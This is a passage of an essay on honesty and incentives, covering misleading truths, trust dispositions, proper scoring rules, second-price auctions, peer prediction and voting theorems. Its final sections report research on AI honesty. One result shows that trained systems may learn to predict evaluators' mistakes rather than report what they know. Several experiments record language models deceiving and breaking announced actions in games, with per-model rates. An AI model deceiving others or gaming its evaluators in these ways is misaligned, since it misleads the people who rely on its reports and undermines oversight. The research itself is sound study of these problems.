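Yudkowsky had recommended checking whether each sentence was literally true, to notice one's own small distortions. Zack Davis objected in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019) that people rarely need an outright lie to deceive someone. He thought that under pressure the habit could train people to mislead without lying.

Davis takes his example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which the State Science Institute publishes a warning about a new alloy. He imagines the young scientist who drafts the warning. Every test has shown the alloy to be better than steel, but the scientist's boss expects a damning report. So the scientist writes that a sudden fissure may possibly appear after heavy use, asks himself whether this is literally true, and finds that it is. He checks each sentence the same way, and readers conclude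 that the alloy is dangerous.

Davis compares this to a familiar problem in AI alignment. If programmers forbid one harmful way of reaching a goal, an AI system will tend to find the nearest way they have not forbidden. The car seller who disliked literal lies did much the same when she described the smooth ride and did not mention the mechanic.

Davis acknowledges that the ban on lying still has some value, because an enemy who can only select damaging truths can do less harm than one who can invent damaging falsehoods. One version of Yudkowsky's rule also covers questions about when a person would mislead, so someone could ask the scientist when he would mislead. But he could answer accurately only if he realized what he was doing, and Davis thinks people often don't. Davis offered no better theory of honesty.

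### Weighing each lie by its consequences

A more radical response is to give up special rules about speech. On this view, saying something false is an act like any other, and a person should do it whenever the expected benefits outweigh the expected drawbacks. The drawbacks include any harm to the listener, the risk of discovery, the loss of credibility, and damage to institutions that depend on trust.

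This view has some force against people who take pride in never saying anything literally false. A listener who relies on a misleading truth is no better off than one who relies on a lie. A sincere mistake can do him as much harm, so he has to check important claims even when he trusts the speaker. A white lie about a friend's cooking, on the other hand, may not affect any decision.

But someone who weighs each lie separately is a straightforward maximizer. If the hitchhiker decides at his front door by adding up the consequences, he keeps the money, and a driver who can foresee this leaves him in the desert. He would do better to weigh the consequences of his whole way of deciding, and he might then choose a strict rule of keeping promises.

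How often this matters depends on how well other people can see a speaker's character. Most listeners have little time to study it, and they judge it by rough signs such as a confident manner or a good suit. When listeners can see very little, a speaker may do better by weighing each lie than by following a strict rule against lying.

### Hidden and counterfeit dispositions

If nobody can tell the two types apart, a constrained maximizer who is willing to trust strangers is as likely to trust a cheat as to trust one of her own kind. The ratio *p*/*q* is then 1, below the 2 that Gauthier's condition requires even in the most favourable population. If constrained maximizers trust nobody, cheats can't exploit them, but constrained maximizers gain nothing from their constraint.

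Imitation can weaken the case for honesty as much as hidden dispositions can. Suppose four cars in ten are good, half of all sellers are honest, and buyers believe anyone who looks honest and ignore everyone else. Honest sellers always look honest, and they sell the 40% of their cars that are good. A swindler who can imitate the look sells every car, and other swindlers sell none. If 30% of swindlers can imitate it, swindlers sell 30% of their cars on average, so a person who doesn't know whether she could do it should be honest. If 50% can, she should be a swindler. In either case, a swindler who knows she can imitate the look has no reason to be honest.

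Parfit had argued from the start that the best disposition for a self-interested person is to seem trustworthy without being so, and that some people can manage it. According to Parfit, Gauthier eventually gave up the claim that we can't deceive each other. He argued instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would outweigh the losses from keeping promises that one could have broken safely. Parfit asks what those benefits are, if insincere promises work just as well. He considers peace of mind and a good conscience but thinks they are not enough. They would also matter only to someone who already cared about being honest.

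A person whose intentions can be seen may also fail to act on them. The hitchhiker might sincerely intend to pay, convince the driver, and change his mind when he gets home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if she would gain by ignoring it.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use a different kind of visibility to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Their players allow for the chance that others will notice a change of plan in time to respond. In the game above, suppose each player expects the other to keep the agreement unless he notices that she is about to cheat, and then to cheat too. If he notices with probability *α*, cheating gives her (1 − *α*) + *α*/3 on average, so she should keep the agreement if *α* is at least one half. Even a straightforward maximizer would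 do so, but only while the other player still has time to react. The driver lacks this protection because the traveller can change his mind after she has done her part.

Gauthier's argument works best for agents that can't change their minds, such as Danielson's programs, fixed procedures that other programs can read. The encyclopedia suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public. But anyone who relies on reading a program must also know that the program they read is the one that will run.

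## Payments and rules designed to make honesty optimal

A listener who can't see a speaker's disposition may still be able to change what she gains by speaking. The fine for false entries in the car sale did this, but it needed an inspector who could tell when an entry was false. A weather forecaster who says the chance of rain is 90% while believing it is 70% can't be caught that way, because neither rain nor sunshine will prove that she lied. The right payment can still make an honest forecast her most profitable one, however little she cares about honesty. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out such payments and rules, includes theorems showing that rational agents report truthfully under certain rules.

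### Paying for a probability

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability of rain she reported, *r*, and whether it rained. A linear rule pays *r* if it rains and 1 − *r* if it doesn't. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this rule as an example of a natural but poor choice. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p*, her expected payment is *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), or 1 − *p* + (2*p* − 1)*r*. When *p* is above one half, this rises with *r*, so she maximizes it by reporting 1. If she believes the chance is 0.7, she expects 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1.

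The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if it rains and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. Her average payment is then

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which subtracts the square of the difference between her report and her belief. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.79 if she reports 0.7 and 0.75 if she reports 0.9.

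The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a version of this rule in 1950. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if no report beats the truth on average, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. They also prove that such rules come from curves that bend upwards over the probabilities from 0 to 1. When the forecaster reports *r*, the rule uses the straight line that touches the curve at *r*. It pays her the line's height at 1 if it rains, and its height at 0 if it doesn't. Her average payment is the line's height at *p*, her real belief. Each line lies below the curve except where it touches, so she does best with the line that touches at *p*, which she gets by reporting *p*.

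The curve 1 − *r* + *r*² produces the quadratic rule. For a report of 0.7, the tangent line has a height of 0.91 at 1 and 0.51 at 0, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a payment of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Another curve produces the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

### What the theorem assumes about the forecaster

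The forecaster must care only about her score. Suppose an umbrella shop also pays her 0.5*r*, where *r* is the probability of rain she reports. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected total is 0.79 − (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.5*r*, which is highest when she reports 0.95. If the quadratic payment were ten times as large, her best report would fall to 0.725, but no finite payment would bring it down to 0.7.

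Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain seems likely, in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor chooses the hall when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, and the forecaster then gets a kickback worth 0.1. If she believes the chance is 40%, the truth earns her 0.76, while a forecast of 50% earns her 0.75 plus the kickback. She will exaggerate whenever her real belief is between about 18% and 50%.

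If the mayor knows about the kickback, he can deduct 0.1 from her pay whenever he chooses the hall, and she will be honest again. Boutilier proves that in every solution, her payment and her private gain add up to a proper scoring rule. But the mayor has to know the size of her private gain. If the kickback is really 0.14 and he deducts 0.1, she will still exaggerate when she believes the chance is between 30% and 50%. The financial adviser whose fee grows with her client's investment has the same kind of private gain.

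A forecaster who dislikes risk will report a probability closer to 50% than she believes, because this makes her two possible payments more equal. If she values a payment by its square root, she will report about 65% when she believes 70%. Paying her in tickets for a lottery with a single prize removes this incentive, because an agent who maximizes expected utility values each extra chance of the prize equally.

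She must also be unable to affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Suppose a famous analyst forecasts whether a bank will fail. Gloomy forecasts frighten depositors, so if she publishes a probability of *r*, the real probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6*r*. The only forecast she could publish and still believe is 0.5. Under the quadratic rule, it earns her 0.75 on average, less than any other forecast would. Publishing 0 or 1 would earn her the most, 0.8 on average, but the real probability would then be 0.2 or 0.8, respectively.

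Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the highest expected score usually isn't what the expert believes after making it. For yes-or-no questions, if her influence is limited, scoring rules can bring her highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to one she believes after making it. They prove that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes.

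Some forecasters have no single probability to report and may think only that the chance of rain, for example, is between 60% and 80%. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that no strictly proper rule exists for such beliefs. Even a rule that merely avoids rewarding misreports would have to pay the same for every forecast.

Paying several forecasters separately lets them collude. Suppose one believes the chance of rain is 0.5 and another believes it is 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, honest reports earn them a total of 1.74 if it rains and 0.94 if it doesn't. If both report 0.7 instead, they earn 1.82 or 1.02, which is 0.08 more in either case, and they can split the gain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* presents a joint payment rule that prevents this kind of collusion, but leaves open whether any rule can prevent collusion in a broader sense.

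### Second-price auctions

Bidders in an ordinary sealed-bid auction have a reason to understate what the item is worth to them. If a painting is worth $100 to a collector and she bids $100, she gains nothing by winning. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* describes how bidders therefore "shade" their bids. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed that the highest bidder still win but pay only the second-highest bid.

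Under this rule, the collector's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If the highest rival bid is $80, any bid above $80, including $100, wins her the painting for $80. If the highest rival bid is $95, bidding $90 loses her a $5 gain. If it is $110, bidding $120 makes her pay $10 more than the painting is worth to her. Whatever the others do, bidding $100 is never worse than any other bid, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. Dominance is a firmer basis for honesty than equilibrium because she doesn't need to know anything about the other bidders, including whether they are rational.

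Honest bids are higher than shaded ones, which can make up for the money the seller seems to be giving away. Suppose there are two bidders, and each values the painting at some amount between $0 and $100, with all amounts equally likely. In the ordinary auction, each bids half her value in equilibrium. Both auctions then raise an average of about $33.

The proof assumes that the collector knows what the painting is worth to her. In an auction of used cars or drilling rights, she may learn something about the item's value from the other bids, so she may regret bidding her own estimate. The proof also assumes an honest auctioneer, though the rule gives him no reason to be honest. If he opens bids of $100 and $80, he can invent a bid of $99 and charge the winner $19 more. Bidders who expected this would bid less than their true values, as in the ordinary auction.

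### The revelation principle

By a more general theorem, the revelation principle, any outcome that rational agents reach in an equilibrium of some game can also arise in an equilibrium where they report their private information truthfully. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, several economists extended it independently, and Roger Myerson developed it furthest.

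The proof replaces the original game with a machine that plays it for people. In the ordinary auction with two bidders, each bidder reports her value to the machine, which halves it and enters the result as her bid. If the painting is worth $80 to her and she says so, the machine bids $40, which is what she would have bid herself. If she says $60, it bids $30. She could have bid $30 in the original auction but had no reason to, so she has no reason to lie to the machine. The same construction works for any game, because a lie only makes the machine play a strategy that the agent had already rejected.

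Bidders shaded their own bids in the original auction, and now the machine shades them on the bidders' behalf. In the car sale with a compulsory box, where six cars in ten are good, every seller could call her car good and every buyer would buy. A mediator could reproduce this outcome with honest sellers by asking each one in private whether her car was good, then telling the buyer to buy it whatever she answered. The seller would have no reason to lie, because her answer would make no difference, but four buyers in ten would still get bad cars.

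The principle is consistent with the proof that the car sale has no honest equilibrium, because the mediator changes the game. She also has to follow the rule, since the owner of a bad car would lie again if she might pass the answers on to buyers. The Academy explains that economists use truthful mechanisms because they are much easier to search through than all possible games. These mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions, but a researcher can translate the best one back into something more realistic.

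### Questions without a checkable answer

A scoring rule requires an outcome that can be checked, and many questions don't have one. For example, nobody can check whether a reviewer enjoyed a film. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, instead scores her answer by comparing it with another reviewer's.

Suppose films come in two equally common kinds, one that 80% of people enjoy and one that only 20% enjoy. A reviewer who enjoyed a film should think it is 80% likely to be the popular kind, so the chance that another reviewer enjoyed it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If she didn't enjoy it, the chance is 32%. The organizer asks only whether she enjoyed it, converts her answer into a 68% or 32% prediction that the other reviewer will report enjoying it, and pays her for the prediction's accuracy by the quadratic rule. If the other reviewer is honest, she expects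 0.78 if she tells the truth and 0.65 if she lies, so honesty is an equilibrium.

But both reviewers could say they enjoyed every film. Each would then earn 0.90 every time, more than the 0.78 they would earn by being honest, and a reviewer who said otherwise would get 0.54. They could also both say the opposite of what they thought and still earn 0.78. Ann and Ben faced the same choice between a truthful and an inverted code. The problem is worse here because a dishonest equilibrium can pay the reviewers more than the honest one.

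The organizer also has to know the percentages in advance. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes this requirement by asking people what they think and what share of others will agree. It rewards them for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

The reason this works is that a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose a large audience has seen a film of the popular kind. The 80% who enjoyed it predict that 68% of people did, and the rest predict 32%, so the average prediction is about 61%. "I enjoyed it" is therefore surprisingly popular. With a film of the other kind, "I didn't enjoy it" is. Someone who enjoyed the film thinks there is an 80% chance that it is the popular kind, so she expects the truthful answer to earn more. (Prelec's formula uses logarithms and a different kind of average, but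 the reasoning is the same.)

Prelec proved that telling the truth is an equilibrium if people start with the same beliefs and reason correctly from their own opinions. But if everyone swapped the words "enjoyed" and "didn't enjoy" in both their answers and their predictions, each person would earn the same as they would by telling the truth. No payment that depends only on comparing answers can rule this out, because it treats the words as interchangeable labels. As in the bus game, something outside the payoffs, such as the ordinary meaning of the words, has to lead people to the truthful equilibrium.

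### Voting, and a proof that no rule will do

An election usually can't include payments for honest votes, so the voting rule itself would have to make honesty optimal. Suppose seven people each vote for one of three candidates, A, B and C, with ties broken alphabetically. Three voters like A best and three like B best. The seventh, Carol, likes C best, then B, then A. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins, which is the worst result for Carol. If she votes for B instead, B wins.

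Holding a runoff or letting people rank all the candidates does not completely fix this. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about every possible rule that uses voters' rankings to pick one winner without any element of chance. If at least three candidates could win under such a rule, then either one particular voter always gets her favourite among them, or there is some situation in which a voter gains by submitting a false ranking.

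Its proof assumes only that no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking and that each of three or more candidates can win. From these assumptions, it derives what any such rule must be like.

1. Suppose A wins, and one voter then changes her ballot without moving anyone from below A to above A. A must still win. If B won instead, a voter who had preferred B to A would have gained by submitting the new ballot in place of her true one. A voter who had preferred A to B still does on the new ballot, so if that were her true ranking, she would gain by submitting the old one.
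2. It follows that a candidate whom everyone ranks first must win.
3. Now suppose everyone ranks A first and B last, so that A wins. Move B to the top of one ballot after another. By the end B must win, so there is one voter whose ballot changes the winner from A to B.
4. By comparing ballots that place a third candidate, C, in different positions, one can show that this voter can always get A elected by ranking A first, whatever the others do.
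5. The same argument gives every other candidate a voter with this power. It must be the same voter each time, since otherwise two people could each force the election of a different candidate. This voter is a dictator.

The car sale was a single counterexample to a general claim. This theorem shows that every voting rule except dictatorship has its own counterexample, a case where a voter gains by lying. It does not show that voters will often lie, since Carol could be sure of gaining only if she knew how the other six would vote.

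The theorem assumes that voters might rank the candidates in any order. When the possible rankings are limited, some rules can make honesty optimal. Suppose five people are setting a thermostat, and their ideal temperatures are 17, 19, 20, 22 and 25 degrees. Each is less satisfied the further the temperature is from her ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the thermostat is set to the middle request and everyone is honest, the temperature will be 20. The person who wants 22 can't raise it by asking for 30, because 20 will still be the middle request, and asking for less than 20 would lower it. Nobody else can gain by lying either.

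A rule that used the average would give people a reason to lie. The honest average is 20.6, and the person who wants 22 could get exactly that by asking for 29. So restricting people's preferences allows some rules to make honesty optimal, but not every reasonable rule does. The second-price auction also depends on restricted preferences, because it assumes that bidders care only about whether they win and what they pay. With only two candidates, ordinary majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie.

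### Training an AI system to report what it knows

All these theorems take an agent's goals as given and design rewards so that honesty serves those goals. An AI system's developers partly shape its goals through training, so they might hope to make it honest even when nobody will reward its answers. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" refers to facts that the people asking can't observe.

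Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system considers it the most probable answer. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with enough information will be honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, without having to look inside the system.

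The difficulty arises after training. In one example from Friedl and colleagues, developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that are all accurate. Later, the system examines code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest system will label the code faulty, but a system that has learned to predict the engineer's verdict will label it correct. They call this second kind of system an evaluation simulator.

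Both systems would have given the same answers throughout training and earned the same rewards, so a training method that doesn't favor one over the other when their rewards are equal may produce either. Friedl and colleagues prove this for any evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that is fully capable, as measured by the training rewards, will be an evaluation simulator, because predicting the mistakes earns more reward than honesty.

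When the evaluator is flawless, the theorem shows only that a dishonest system may result, not how likely this is. Real training methods may favour some systems over others that perform equally well, perhaps because the favoured ones are simpler to learn, and it isn't clear whether this would make honest systems more likely. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. Finally, it assumes that people and the system divide up the world in the same way, which Friedl and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of advanced AI.

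Scoring rules don't solve the problem because they require someone to observe the outcome, and here nobody can. They also encourage honesty only while the payments continue, but developers want a system to answer honestly after its training has ended.

### Language models in signalling games

Several experiments have tested what language models say when a false statement could benefit them. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) studied eight models from 2023 and 2024. In the basic version of the game, the model secretly chose A or B and sent the other player a message in its own words. The other player then chose. The prompts did not mention deception. Taylor and Bergen counted a trial as deceptive if the message named the action the model had not chosen.

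The experiment used three games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose opponent knows her choice will lose. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by choosing A, but B is safer. In the third game, called Nihilism, nobody wins anything. The experiment also included Matching Pennies with the message arriving after the other player had chosen, and with a reminder that lying is morally wrong. The table shows how often each model was deceptive in 144 trials.

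| Model | Matching Pennies | Stag Hunt | Nihilism | Message too late to matter | Moral reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 5% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 22% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 28% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
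| Llama 3 70b | 49% | 42% | 22% | 17% | 40% |

The five models at the bottom deceived significantly more often when a lie could help them than when the message came too late or there was nothing to win. In 164 of the 172 deceptive Stag Hunt trials, the model announced A but had chosen B. This fits Aumann's point that each player wants the other to take the risk, whatever she plans to do herself.

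Taylor and Bergen also suggest that better reasoners adjust their deception more to the situation, but the evidence is weak. They compared seven models' scores on a mathematics test with three measures of this adjustment, and only one correlation was statistically significant. The models are long out of date and may have learned standard strategies for these games from their training data.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models for a different kind of dishonesty, departing from an announced action. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, six games for three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked what it would actually do. On average, models departed from their own announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B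 to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one three-player game, everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers. If anyone does, volunteers get nothing and the others get $1 each. When all three players have announced that they will volunteer, one can back out and gain $1 without harming the group. Models took opportunities like this 72.9% of the time. When breaking their promise was profitable but would harm the group, they did so 38.4% of the time. Their written reasoning usually did not mention that they were breaking a promise.

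It's debatable whether they were. The experimenters had assigned the announcements and prompted the models to maximize their payouts, without asking them to keep their word. The models behaved much as agents with that goal should when announcements don't directly affect payouts, but this doesn't show how they would treat promises they had chosen to make.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), models with different personas wrote their own messages over repeated rounds. Benevolent models never broke a commitment to cooperate, and neutral models broke theirs 1.1% of the time. Models with a deceptive persona broke 84% of theirs, and both sides ended up worse off as trust declined. All the models played by the same rules, so the difference in honesty came from the persona.

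Revealing the truth can also be in an adviser's own interest. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested as advisers revealed more than the equilibrium predicts, but their losses would have been larger if they had been vague, because the receiver had learned to correct for their exaggeration. When the prompt hinted at the equilibrium, their losses rose in 29 of 32 comparisons. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would reveal what it knows in any case or only while doing so benefits it.
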